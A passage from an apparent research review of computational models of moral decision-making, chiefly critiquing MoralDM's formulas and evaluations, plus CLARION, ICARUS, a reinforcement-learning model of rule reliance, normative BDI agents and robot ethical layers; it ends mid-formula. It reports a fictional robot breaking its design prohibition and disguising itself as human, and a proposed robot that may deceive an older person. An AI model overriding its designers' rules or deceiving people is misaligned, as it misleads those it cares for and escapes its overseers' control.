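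MoralDM uses a stored list to look for protected values. Dehghani's doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009), prints the list in full. Each of the ten entries pairs a kind of thing with a kind of event. Some are broad, such as a person dying or a forest being cut down. Others are narrow, such as a factory worker losing a job or an army operating in a nature reserve, and were probably added with particular dilemmas in mind. The program can recognise that a dilemma involves something on the list, but it cannot work out why anything should be there.

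### From simplified English to logic

The experimenters first rewrite each dilemma in simplified English. A language system called EA NLU then helps them translate it into predicate calculus, a logic that represents objects, their properties and the relations between them. When a word such as "in" has several meanings, the system displays them and the experimenter picks one. The program also draws on 1.2 million facts about everyday things, mostly from the ResearchCyc knowledge base.

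Dehghani and colleagues used this procedure to limit what they call tailorability, the risk that researchers will represent a dilemma in whatever way makes their program succeed. Other projects used the same language system and vocabulary, so there was less room to adjust them to suit MoralDM. But the experimenters still controlled the wording. In their version of the convoy dilemma, they wrote that the order "will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp". A robot in a real emergency would have to work out what its order would cause. Briggs's soda can example shows how easily that can go wrong.

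### The convoy in numbers

MoralDM next adds up the consequences of each option. Redirecting the convoy saves 1,000 people and costs 100, which gives a utility of 900. Doing nothing gets −900. The program then checks whether the two utilities are close together or far apart, using a simplified version of a method that the computer scientist Dague had developed for reasoning about orders of magnitude. For two quantities *A* and *B*, and a number *k* between 0 and 1, it defines three relations:

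- *A* is close to *B* if |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|);
- *A* is distant from *B* if |*A* − *B*| > *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|);
- a third relation, which plays no part in the convoy case, holds if |*A*| ≤ *k* × |*B*|.

A higher *k* makes more pairs count as close, so the program becomes less sensitive to the numbers. The program starts from *k* = 1 − |*a*|/|*b*|, where *a* and *b* are the two utilities. It then computes an adjustment ε, which is *k*/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below one half and (1 − *k*)/*k* otherwise. If the dilemma involves a protected value, the program adds ε to *k*; otherwise it subtracts ε.

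For the convoy, 900 and −900 give *k* = 1 − 900/900 = 0, so ε = 0/1 = 0. Dehghani and colleagues also get *k* = 0, but they give ε as 1, which their formula produces only when *k* = 1/2. They then add ε to *k* to get *k* = 1 and conclude that the utilities are close.

Even with ε = 1, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800 and the larger absolute value is 900, so the utilities would count as close only if *k* were at least 2. Under the published formulas, they are distant with or without a protected value. The convoy would then go to the second camp under MoralDM's rules. Most participants chose the opposite, and the program reportedly did too.

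The other accounts of the program don't correct this. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, gives the same formulas and values. A third paper, *MoralDM*, also by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, refers readers to that one for the details of *k*. The dissertation repeats *k* = 0 and ε = 1.

However, the appendix to the dissertation lists some of the program's rules, and they compare different numbers. Instead of the total utilities of the two options, they compare the two effects of redirecting the convoy, 100 people lost and 1,000 saved. This gives *k* = 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9 and ε = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The rules give the 100 a minus sign, which again makes the numbers too far apart, but if the final comparison ignores the sign, everything comes out as Dehghani and colleagues intended:

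| Numbers compared | *k* and ε | With a protected value | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and −900, by the formulas | 0 and 0 | Distant (1,800 > 0) | Distant (1,800 > 0) |
| 900 and −900, with the printed ε | 0 and 1 | Distant (1,800 > 900) | Distant (1,800 > 0) |
| −100 and 1,000 | 0.9 and 0.11 | Distant (1,100 > 1,011) | Distant (1,100 > 789) |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.9 and 0.11 | Close (900 < 1,011) | Distant (900 > 789) |

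The program probably did what the last row shows, which would mean the error is in the worked example and not in the software. This is an inference, because the appendix lists only the higher-level rules and omits the one that makes the final comparison.

If it is right, the starting value of *k* puts any two positive quantities exactly on the border between close and distant. Adding ε always makes them close, and subtracting it always makes them distant. In a dilemma like the convoy's, a million lives saved and one lost would also count as close. Baron and Spranca described people as less sensitive to quantity when a protected value is at stake, but this program would be completely insensitive to it.

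The program also adjusts *k* for the causal structure of a dilemma, but the two accounts of how it does so contradict each other. In experiments by the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich, people were more willing to move the source of the harm, by throwing a bomb away from nine restaurant guests and killing one person on the patio, than to move a victim, by throwing one guest onto the bomb. In 2008, Dehghani and colleagues wrote that the program was less sensitive to numbers when someone acts on the source of the harm. According to the dissertation, it is less sensitive when someone acts on the victim, which is the version that fits the experiments.

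### Rules and analogies in parallel

The program passes the result of this comparison to two modules that work at the same time. The rule module has three methods. If the dilemma involves no protected value, it chooses the option with the higher utility. It does the same if the dilemma involves a protected value but the outcomes are distant. If the dilemma involves a protected value and the outcomes are close, it is supposed to choose the option that doesn't violate the value. For the convoy, it chooses to do nothing.

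But people die in the convoy dilemma whichever option is chosen, so it isn't obvious which one violates the value. The rule printed in the dissertation doesn't depend on the answer, because it selects whichever option is labelled as inaction. In a similar dilemma about factory jobs, the program's stored record marks both options as involving a protected value, and the program again chooses inaction. So the rule that separates MoralDM from a cost-benefit calculation is just a preference for inaction.

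The analogy module is based on structure mapping, the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. It holds that people compare two situations by matching the relations within them, such as what causes what, and give less weight to surface features such as trucks or factories. They can then use what they know about one situation to fill gaps in what they know about the other. The Structure-Mapping Engine is a program that does this with descriptions in logic and scores each match.

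In the factory dilemma, an office can withdraw money from a plant with 50 workers, who would lose their jobs, and use it to save a plant with 500. The Structure-Mapping Engine matches withdrawing the money with redirecting the convoy, the 50 workers with the 100 refugees, and the 500 workers with the 1,000. Because MoralDM chose to do nothing about the factories, it infers that it should do nothing about the convoy.

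MoralDM compares a new dilemma with every case in its memory. It accepts a match only if the similarity score is above a threshold and both cases have the same relation, close or distant, between their outcomes. It then takes the choice that the largest number of accepted cases support. Dehghani set the threshold at 0.45 after trying several values on four scenarios from the test set, so those four were no longer an independent test. The next higher threshold that Dehghani tried, 0.5, would have excluded the match between the factories and the convoy, which scored 0.474.

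If only one module finds an answer, MoralDM uses that answer, and if the modules disagree, the rule module prevails. By the time of the dissertation, Dehghani had changed this policy so that a very similar past case could override the rules. Any designer of a hybrid agent has to decide whether a rule or a learned response should win such a conflict, but the experiments provide little evidence about which policy is better, because a module that failed usually gave no answer, which left no conflict to resolve.

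### MoralDM and the Companion architecture

Kenneth Forbus, who led the Northwestern group, has also developed a cognitive architecture called Companion. In *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, Forbus and Hinrichs (2017) describe it as a basis for software that would collaborate with people over long periods. They believe that human thinking depends heavily on analogy and on qualitative descriptions such as "close" and "distant". MoralDM uses both and is one of their examples, which, according to a note in the article, include only models that use the entire architecture.

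The earlier evidence suggests otherwise. None of the three papers by Dehghani and colleagues mentions Companion. They name only FIRE, the reasoning engine MoralDM was built on. Northwestern University's *The FIRE Manual* (2004) describes it as a general tool for building systems that reason over large knowledge bases. In *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning* (2016), Joseph Blass, a doctoral student in the group, still listed a Companion running an extended MoralDM as the goal of a future thesis.

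The 2008 program therefore most likely shared tools with the architecture but didn't run inside it, though a later version may have. Its results are evidence about combining rules with analogies. They don't show that a moral agent benefits from general machinery for attention, memory and action, which was Wallach and colleagues' reason for choosing LIDA.

### Scores on the psychologists' dilemmas

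Dehghani and colleagues counted a choice as correct if most participants in the original study had made it. Their first experiment used eight scenarios, four from Ritov and Baron and four from Waldmann and Dieterich. The second used all twelve of Ritov and Baron's scenarios.

| Correct choices | Rules alone | Analogy alone | MoralDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (8 scenarios) | 8 | 5 | 8 |
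| Second experiment (12 scenarios) | 8 | 11 | 11 |

In the first experiment, the analogy module failed on the opening scenario because it had no cases in memory. It failed on two others because their causal structure differed too much from that of any stored case. In the second experiment, the rule module failed on four scenarios. One was about Israeli settlements, and the program had no rule stating that many Israelis regard the land as sacred. The analogy module answered three of the four, using cases such as one about saving a nature preserve, but failed on the last.

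Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the program needs both modules, but within each experiment the combination did no better than the stronger module alone. There is still reasonable support for combining them, because a different module was stronger each time and the rules had to solve the first few cases before the analogy module had anything to compare new ones with. This support depends on only 16 different scenarios, since the four by Ritov and Baron appear in both experiments. MoralDM got 15 of the 16 right.

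EA NLU could not translate eight of the twelve scenarios in the second experiment, so the researchers encoded them by hand. Those eight therefore lacked automatic translation's safeguard against tailored encodings.

*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) later revealed a more serious weakness. Blass and Forbus explained that they had left out most of the group's dilemmas because the right answer was always "do nothing", and a system could do well on them by chance. If this was also true of Ritov and Baron's twelve scenarios, as it seems to have been, a program that always answered "do nothing" would have scored 12 out of 12 and beaten MoralDM. Dehghani and colleagues reported that their scores were statistically significant. Eight out of eight would be unlikely from random guessing, but random guessing is the wrong baseline for a program with a built-in preference for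 inaction.

The third experiment tested whether the analogy module improves as it stores more cases. The researchers took the eight solved scenarios from the first experiment and formed all 254 possible libraries of one to seven cases. With each library, they tested the module on the scenarios left out. With more cases in memory, it answered more often and got more answers right. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the increase was not statistically significant. With seven cases stored, the module got six of the eight scenarios right and two wrong.

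More experience therefore made the module more likely to give an answer, but no less likely to give a wrong one. The 254 libraries make the experiment look larger than it was, because they were all drawn from the same eight scenarios. The results describe the module's performance on those eight well, but they reveal little about how it would handle new ones.

### The same dilemmas in Iran

Dehghani later presented Ritov and Baron's four scenarios from the first experiment to 270 people in Iran. Two thirds of them regarded human life as a protected value, and 79% of those chose to redirect the convoy, the opposite of the answer that had counted as correct for MoralDM. Many reasoned that it is justified to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one.

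Dehghani interpreted this as a distinct kind of moral reasoning, in which people hold a value sacred but still give up part of it to preserve the rest, and linked it to the importance of sacrifice in Iranian culture. After Dehghani added a rule for such sacrifices, the program matched the Iranian majority on all four scenarios. Because Dehghani added the rule after seeing the answers, the match shows that MoralDM is easy to adjust, but not that it can predict what people in another country will say.

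The Iranian participants' answers also cast doubt on the analogy between the convoy and the factories. Only 23% treated the factory jobs as a protected value, compared with 67% for human life. The two dilemmas have the same structure, but most of the participants saw them as different kinds of problem. A program that matches structures will miss this difference unless someone encodes the different status of jobs and lives.

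Psychologists can use a score against human majorities to test whether a model reproduces what people do, but the score is a poor measure of whether a machine chooses well. Leaving the convoy alone lets 1,000 people die instead of 100, which many philosophers would call a mistake. Under MoralDM's measure, that choice is right for one group of participants and wrong for another. The measure also ignores the size of a majority, so a dilemma that divides people almost evenly counts as much as one on which nearly everyone agrees.

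### Eight confusable cases

Blass and Forbus gave the analogy module a harder test, using eight scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich arranged in four pairs like the two about the bomb. In each pair, people generally accept one action and reject the other, although both sacrifice and save the same numbers of people. The usual explanation is the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids it as the means. The person on the patio dies as a side effect of moving the bomb, while the guest thrown onto the bomb is the means of stopping it.

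These pairs are difficult for a program that reasons from similar cases, because the most similar case is usually the one with the opposite answer. The original MoralDM also compared each dilemma with every case in its memory, which would take far too long if it had as many memories as a person. Blass and Forbus therefore added two programs from the same research group. MAC/FAC roughly compares the dilemma with all the stored cases and passes at most three to the Structure-Mapping Engine. SAGE merges similar cases into a generalization and records how often each fact occurs in them. Details found in only a few cases, such as a bomb or a trolley, drop out, and the shared structure remains.

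They compared four ways of matching a new dilemma to stored material: searching the generalizations, searching the individual cases, searching both together, and comparing the dilemma with every case. Searching the generalizations worked exactly as well as the exhaustive comparison. With one to four stored cases, the quicker searches did not differ significantly, but with five to seven, searching the generalizations worked better than searching the individual cases. It also found a usable match sooner. With all seven other cases in memory, every method except searching the individual cases alone got all eight scenarios right.

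This is good evidence that generalizing helps a program find the relevant precedent. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the program rejects any match whose implications contradict its stored facts. Blass and Forbus point out that with this check the program could give only the right answer or none. Their accuracy scores therefore measured how often it found a precedent it could use.

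The check could exclude every wrong answer because, before making any comparison, the program used hand-written rules to work out several facts about each dilemma, including whether the action harms someone as a means of preventing a worse outcome. Each stored case also included its correct choice and a justification in terms of these facts. For example, if the program is solving the dilemma of the bomb on the patio, it might retrieve the case of the guest thrown onto the bomb. The justification for that case implies that the person on the patio is also used as a means. The rules have already established that this is false, so the program rejects the match.

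Blass and Forbus write that their program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. However, they had supplied the distinction on which the principle rests, and the program learned from the cases which side of that distinction people accept. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and acknowledge that the eight cases cover a very narrow area.

They also report that their exhaustive search did better than the 2008 version, which reached 75% at most, on the same eight cases. However, the cases appear to differ, since all of theirs come from Waldmann and Dieterich, while half of the eight used in 2008 came from Ritov and Baron. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to the choice of cases rather than the new check.

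The news site R&D World reported that a system of this kind can learn from a handful of stories to decide as people do in psychology experiments. That is accurate for these eight dilemmas, where a single distinction determines every answer. A story about a broken promise or an unfair share would depend on other distinctions, and somebody would have to write rules for detecting them before the program could learn from the story.

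## Other models compared with human moral judgments

MoralDM combines rules with precedents, but researchers have also tried to explain moral judgment with other general mechanisms. In the CLARION architecture, a person's motives shape what they find permissible. In ICARUS, another cognitive architecture, moral reasoning uses the same concepts and skills as any other task. Every hybrid agent has to decide when to follow a moral rule and when to weigh costs and benefits instead, and a model by Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder learns this from experience.

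### Motives in CLARION

If the household robot ran on CLARION, its implicit level might incline it to reach for the neighbour's wrench while its explicit level held the rule about borrowing. The architecture would combine the two into one choice. *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture* (Wilson, Sun and Lynch, 2012) also describes a motivational part, divided into drives and goals. Each drive has a strength, and some drives are basic, such as hunger, while others are social, such as a concern for fairness. A metacognitive part sets goals in response to the drives and can adjust how the other parts work.

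Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, used CLARION to compare two theories. Their emotion-reason model follows the usual dual-process account of the runaway-train dilemmas. In their motive model, implicit and explicit processes work together without a sharp division between emotion and reason, and the person's motives influence the result.

*How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews nine implemented systems, describes Bretz and Sun's tests of an emotion-reason model and a motive model. In variants of the runaway-train dilemma, both models rated how permissible it was to take an action such as pushing a person onto the tracks or pressing a button that drops someone there. Bretz and Sun compared the ratings and simulated response times with those of human participants. The emotion-reason model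 reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on the impersonal dilemmas, in which the harm is less direct. The motive model reproduced all the main features of the data.

Some of these data predate the motive model and were originally used as evidence for the emotion-reason theory. Matching them shows that the model can reproduce known results, which is easier than predicting new ones. A modeller must also set the strengths of the model's drives. If the modeller chose them to reproduce the ratings, a good match would be unsurprising. The match would be much stronger evidence for the model if the strengths came from a separate measure of people's motives, or if the modeller set them using some dilemmas and then predicted the ratings for others.

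Comparing the two models is more informative than looking at either model's match with human judgments alone, because both ran in the same architecture and were tested against the same data. But Bretz and Sun built both models and favoured the motive theory, so the emotion-reason model's failure on impersonal dilemmas may come from how they implemented that theory and not from the theory itself.

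Neither model acts on its judgments. The simulation takes in a coded dilemma and produces numbers, so it can accurately model how people rate pushing a stranger off a bridge without providing a way for a robot to choose an action in that situation.

### Everyday thinking in ICARUS

ICARUS separates concepts, which describe situations and goals, from skills, which describe ways to achieve those goals. Its designers wanted thinking to stay close to perception and action, so every symbol refers to something the agent senses or can do, or to an imagined version of either. The household robot could use a concept to recognise "taking something without asking" and a skill, "ask the owner first", to avoid it.

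Wayne Iba and Pat Langley implemented a view of moral cognition in ICARUS, which led them to suggest that morality is a special case of everyday cognition. Wallach and colleagues made a similar claim for LIDA, but LIDA's moral design was not a running system at the time, as Iba and Langley's was. Still, a program that handles a moral case with ordinary concepts and skills shows only that these are enough for that case, and people might use something more specialised.

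Deciding between these possibilities would require comparing ICARUS's judgments with human ones, and Iba and Langley's summary of their work reports no such comparison. Hajdas found three systems whose builders compared them with human data or findings, and ICARUS was not among them. This is weak evidence that no comparison exists, because the only architectures Hajdas searched for by name were ACT-R, Soar and LIDA. This report therefore treats ICARUS's moral reasoning as implemented but not tested against people.

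### Learning how far to trust moral rules

Cushman traced moral judgments to how people learn what to do. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2023) extended this idea to how people learn which way of deciding to use. Suppose someone tells a white lie to spare a friend's feelings, and it ends badly. On Cushman's account, they become less inclined to lie. Maier and colleagues add that they may also become less inclined to weigh costs and benefits the next time they consider breaking a different rule.

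The 2023 paper reported one large online experiment. A fuller version, *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* and reported four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. The researchers use "cost–benefit reasoning" to mean a naive kind that considers how many people the most obvious outcomes would affect and how likely those outcomes are.

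One version of their model keeps a value *Q* for each strategy, which represents how well it expects that strategy to turn out. After each decision, it updates the value of the strategy that produced the decision:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (*J* − old *Q*)

*J* is the person's own rating of how good or bad the outcome was, from −1 to 1, and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the outcome was better than expected, the value rises. The model then turns the two values into a probability of using cost-benefit reasoning next time:

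*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*τ*(*Q*c − *Q*r)))

*Q*c is the value for cost-benefit reasoning, *Q*r is the value for following rules, and *τ* determines how closely choices follow the values.

As an invented example, suppose both values start at 0, *α* is 0.5 and *τ* is 2. At first, the person is equally likely to use either strategy. They break a rule for the greater good and rate the outcome 0.8, which raises *Q*c to 0.4 and the probability of using cost-benefit reasoning next time to 69%. If they use it again and rate the outcome −0.6, *Q*c falls to −0.1 and the probability to 45%.

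Another version counts each strategy's good and bad outcomes and estimates the probability that the strategy will lead to a good one. The estimate is (*a* + good) / (2*a* + good + bad), where *a* is the strength of an initial belief that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. With *a* = 2, three good outcomes and no bad ones give 5/7, or about 71%. Maier and colleagues call this version model-based because it builds a simple model of what each strategy leads to, whereas the version with *Q* values is model-free. Unlike the *Q* version, the model-based version ignores how good or bad an outcome was.

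### Thirteen dilemmas with opposite lessons

To test the model, Maier and colleagues gave each participant 13 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, set in 1987, passengers on a sinking ferry are climbing a rope ladder to the deck. A man ahead of them has frozen from fear or cold and blocks the way. Participants decide whether to push him off, which will probably kill him but let the others escape.

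After each choice, participants read what happened. The experimenters had randomly assigned them to one of two groups. In one group, cost-benefit choices always turned out well overall and rule-following choices badly, so pushing the man off the ladder saved the other passengers. In the other group, the results were reversed. If participants pushed the man, his foot caught and he pulled the ladder down with him, trapping everyone. If they left him alone, he soon fell by himself and the others climbed to safety.

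In other dilemmas, following the moral rule meant taking action. For example, a vet had to decide whether to quit a job that involved animal experiments to develop vaccines. Cost-benefit reasoning favoured the proposed action in eight of the 13 dilemmas, and a moral rule favoured it in the other five. This mix helped the researchers separate learning about strategies from simply learning that acting, or not acting, turns out well.

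In the first experiment, with 387 participants, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last in the group where that option succeeded. In the group where following rules succeeded, the share fell from 56% to 44%. The researchers had preregistered both predictions, and the other three experiments gave similar results. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, this is strong evidence that the outcomes caused the change.

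The evidence that people were learning about strategies is more mixed. Maier and colleagues compared their models with models that learn only about acting and about not acting. The table gives the estimated share of participants whose choices each kind of learning explained best.

| Experiment | Strategies (cost-benefit group) | Acting or not (cost-benefit group) | Strategies (rule group) | Acting or not (rule group) |
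|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.4% | 5.2% | 27.9% | 67.3% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 5.0% | 35.8% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 11.1% | 41.9% | 53.5% |

The model of strategy learning explains the behavior of nearly everyone in the group where cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, but only a minority of the group where following rules succeeded. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because there is one strategy of weighing costs and benefits but many rules. Someone who learned from one dilemma to tell the truth could not apply that lesson to the ferry dilemma. They propose testing this by using the same rule in every dilemma. If they are right, a single value for "following rules" is too coarse, and a better model would keep a separate value for each rule.

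The model also explains choices better than judgments. Before deciding, participants rated how morally right each proposed action was, and these ratings changed less than their choices did. In the second experiment, the change in ratings was not statistically significant in either group, although there was an overall effect across the experiments. Participants may have thought they were meant to rate the act itself, regardless of its consequences.

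### How far the learning carries over

Learning about strategies also changed participants' answers and choices outside the 13 dilemmas. In the second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked participants to divide £200 between two medical charities. One supported trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supported conventional research. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision with real money. On average, the group that had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave £97.70 to the charity supporting infection trials, and the other group gave £86.73.

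In the third experiment, the researchers detected no effect on donations across all participants, but they found one among those whose choices showed that they had learned about strategies. They repeated this result in the fourth experiment, where they measured donations about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers. Participants were therefore probably not just trying to please the experimenters. How long the effect lasts beyond a few hours is unknown.

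Most participants' choices in the main experiments fitted the model-based version better than the one with *Q* values, but the experiments weren't designed to separate the two. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that was. In it, 130 people made the same decision 125 times. They could send a runaway wagon full of pathogens left towards a city's reservoir, where it might give 100 people a disease that kills about 2% of its victims, or right, down a closed track where it might kill a colleague. Either route could also turn out to be harmless. In 30% of trials, an unreliable computer sent the wagon the opposite way from the one chosen.

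These errors make the two kinds of learning distinguishable. A purely model-free learner repeats whatever it chose before a good outcome, even if the computer did the opposite. A model-based learner attributes the good outcome to the other track and becomes less likely to repeat the choice. When the computer had worked properly, participants repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the rates were almost identical, at 88.6% and 88.7%. A mixture of the two kinds of learning would produce this pattern, since they have opposite effects on choice after an error.

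Outcomes changed only about three choices in a hundred. The reservoir was also always on the left, so participants could have learned which track to choose without learning about rules. The experiment is better evidence about how people learn from outcomes than about whether they learn to trust a strategy.

### What lets reasoning take over

In the CLARION emotion-reason model, a slow calculation has to overcome a quick emotional response. In the motive model, motives influence how implicit and explicit processes combine, so control doesn't simply pass from one to the other. A robot with a strong concern for its owner might reason that it should take the wrench, while one with a strong respect for property might not. This may describe people well, but it is risky in a hybrid agent because the motive that makes a wrong act attractive can also influence the reasoning that is supposed to check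 it.

ICARUS normally carries out a stored skill if one fits its goal, and turns to problem solving if none does. This resembles LIDA's switch from fast to slow processing, and it has the same weakness, because nothing prompts an agent to deliberate when it already has a well-practised way of doing wrong.

The model by Maier and colleagues instead chooses between rules and cost-benefit reasoning based on each strategy's past results. It is the only one of the three whose explanation of control researchers have tested by experiment. They changed which strategy succeeded and found that people changed how much they relied on it. But neither strategy is always fast or slow. Maier and colleagues point out that someone who picks the rule-following option may be acting on an emotional reaction rather than thinking about a rule. Their equations also do not represent how long a decision takes, so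 the model cannot be used to determine when an agent should stop deliberating.

The model also selects a strategy regardless of the stakes. The same two values apply to every dilemma, so it is equally likely to use cost-benefit reasoning whether breaking a rule would save three people or three hundred, and whether it would mean borrowing a wrench or pushing a man off a ladder. The model does not determine what either strategy recommends, because the experimenters had already labelled the options. It predicts people's choices in written dilemmas, and a robot that used it would need other parts to recognise the relevant rule, estimate the consequences and carry out the decision.

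### Why matching people does not make an agent safe

A model of people succeeds if it reproduces what they do, including their mistakes. In the first experiment by Maier and colleagues, 44% of the group in which following rules led to good outcomes still chose the cost-benefit option on the last dilemma, even though that choice had always ended badly. A perfect model would reproduce that 44%, but the designer of a moral agent would want it to learn faster. Hajdas notes that researchers who model human moral reasoning often accept poor moral behaviour if it matches the variation among people, whereas those who build moral robots aim for the best behaviour they can define.

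The formula for choosing a strategy also includes some randomness. If *Q*r is 0.8, *Q*c is −0.8 and *τ* is 2, the model uses cost-benefit reasoning in about 4% of decisions, despite strong experience against it. That is reasonable when modeling inconsistent humans, but a care robot should not break a well-supported rule in one decision out of 25. A designer could make the robot always choose the strategy with the higher value, but it might then never discover that the other one had become better.

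In 2023, Maier and colleagues suggested that their architecture could make AI decisions safer and more robust, partly because people do well by relying on both rules and cost-benefit reasoning. The two strategies fail in different situations, so an agent with both can sometimes avoid the failures of each. This is a good argument for including both strategies, but it does not show that learning from outcomes will give each the right amount of control.

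In the experiments, the researchers used the same 13 dilemmas to teach one group to break rules more often and the other to follow them. Participants adapted sensibly to the outcomes they saw, but the researchers had written those outcomes. Someone who controlled an agent's experience could weaken its respect for rules in the same way. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that people formed new moral preferences from feedback within 30 trials, even when the experimenters' rules were arbitrary.

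People can also learn the wrong lesson from ordinary experience. According to UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lieder, *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), people who attend to how their past actions affected distant others learn to consider those others more, while people who attend mainly to the effects on their own group become more tribal.

An agent that learns from results must also be able to see them. Maier and colleagues expect moral learning to work best where people get frequent, prompt and accurate feedback, but they acknowledge that real consequences are often delayed, ambiguous or hidden. For example, a care robot might humiliate a patient who says nothing, and the robot would then have no bad outcome to learn from.

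Rare disasters are even harder to handle. If an agent using the counting version, with *a* = 2, has broken safety rules 20 times without harm, it estimates a 92% chance that the next violation will turn out well. If that violation kills someone, the estimate falls only to 88%, because the model counts a death as one bad outcome, the same as a minor disappointment. The version with *Q* values takes severity into account, but its ratings stop at −1, so one death and a thousand deaths could have the same effect. A designer could exempt some prohibitions from learning, but would then have to decide in advance which rules the agent may never learn to break.

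## Agents and robots demonstrated in simulated worlds and laboratories

Unlike a program that rates written dilemmas, an agent that acts has to do its ordinary job while it applies moral rules. CareBot was the LIDA group's attempt at such an agent. Other groups gave their agents explicit moral rules, put the rules into robots, or counted how often their agents chose well.

### The robot and the baby

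A belief-desire-intention agent chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans. The basic model has no separate component for social rules, which Tufiş and Ganascia added in *Normative rational agents* (2012). Each norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. It specifies what it applies to, what activates it and when it expires, and it can carry a sanction and a reward.

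The agent stores each norm it receives and treats it as active once it believes the activating condition holds. It then checks whether following the norm would conflict with its other norms or its current intentions. If there is no conflict, an obligation becomes a desire, and a prohibition becomes a desire to avoid what is prohibited. If there is a conflict, the agent compares the consequences of its options and breaks the norm if keeping it would be worse. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues also treat norms as constraints that an agent can violate.

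The main scenario comes from a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A household robot called R781 looks after a neglected baby, Travis, who won't eat and may die without human love. A design rule forbids the robot to love him. When it asks his mother for help, she swears at it and tells it to love the baby itself.

The program represents her outburst as an obligation to love Travis that starts at once and never expires. This contradicts the design rule, so the robot examines its plans. To heal Travis it must feed him, and he will eat only if he gets love. The robot can avoid a contradiction either by loving, feeding and healing him or by not loving him. It believes that failing to love him has worse consequences than healing him, so it breaks the prohibition. In the story, it disguises itself as a human and imitates the way mothers talk to babies.

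The robot infers that healing depends on feeding and that feeding depends on love, but its programmers supplied the comparison that decides the outcome. It also doesn't have to interpret the mother's words, in which a person would probably hear exasperation, because they reach it already labelled as an obligation. It assumes that anyone who sends it a norm is a trusted authority.

It is also unclear what the robot would have done if she had said nothing. It already had the goal of keeping Travis healthy, and its plans already required love. But the published procedure checks for conflicts when a new norm arrives, so the prohibition might have stayed in force while the baby starved.

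*Grafting norms onto the BDI agent model*, the pair's later chapter in the book edited by Trappl, describes a first version of the software. The pair built it with Jade, a platform for software agents, and Jadex, which extends Jade for agents with beliefs and goals. They wrote plans for feeding, healing and loving, and kept the norms in a separate file from the agent's beliefs and goals. They found it hard to devise a measurable evaluation, so they relied on scenarios instead of testing the agent.

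### Simulating an action before allowing it

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield added an "ethical layer" on top of a robot's ordinary controller. The layer generates several possible actions, simulates the consequences of each for the robot and people nearby, and scores the results. It intervenes if one action would turn out clearly better than the others. They ran it on small humanoid Nao robots, with a second robot standing in for a person. When the stand-in headed for a spot the experimenters had marked as dangerous, the first robot stopped pursuing its own goal and moved to intercept it.

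This design deals with part of the problem in Briggs's story about the tower of soda cans. A robot that simulated driving forward would predict that the tower would fall, however the operator worded the order. But a lie about who owned the tower would still deceive it. The design also depends on accurate predictions, which are much easier to make about a robot that walks straight towards a target than about a child.

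An earlier experiment by Winfield's group, with small wheeled robots, exposed a different weakness. One robot had to keep two others from falling into a hole. In 14 of 33 trials it saved neither, because it kept switching between them. Each new simulation was reasonable, but the robot had no mechanism for sticking to the choice it had just made. Belief-desire-intention agents have intentions partly to prevent such switching.

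Vanderelst and Winfield also showed that, with a small change to the scoring, the same layer could make the robot compete with the person or work against them. Somebody could therefore misuse the robot by reversing the layer's values, without having to remove the layer like the terrorists in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's story.

### Emotions that choose between theories

José-Antonio Cervantes and colleagues proposed a brain-inspired model of ethical decision-making. It combines ethical rules with the agent's preferences, its good and bad past experiences, and its current emotional state. If a pipe leaked, a household robot built this way might weigh a rule against taking the neighbour's wrench together with its memory of the last flood. Like LIDA, the model treats moral choice as part of a broader account of the mind. It is unclear how much of the model ran as software, so it can safely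 be counted only as a described design.

In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) propose a robot that gets advice from three ethical theories: utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, and the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a more important one. When the theories disagree, moral emotions such as empathy and guilt help determine which advice the robot follows. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, an abstract from the same project at Georgia Tech and Penn State, explains that the team would rather not depend on one theory because philosophers have never agreed on which is correct.

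The team chose two tasks in which honesty and kindness can conflict. In one, the robot plays a game with a child and may lose on purpose. In the other, it helps an older person practise sorting pills and may deceive them to reduce their frustration. The team planned to ask ethics experts what each theory recommends in particular cases, rather than program the theories directly. They would also ask 100 to 200 members of the public what the robot should do. In a new situation, the robot would look for a similar case.

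For the strength of an emotion, Arkin and colleagues adapt a psychological model of guilt. The version for empathy is

empathy = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

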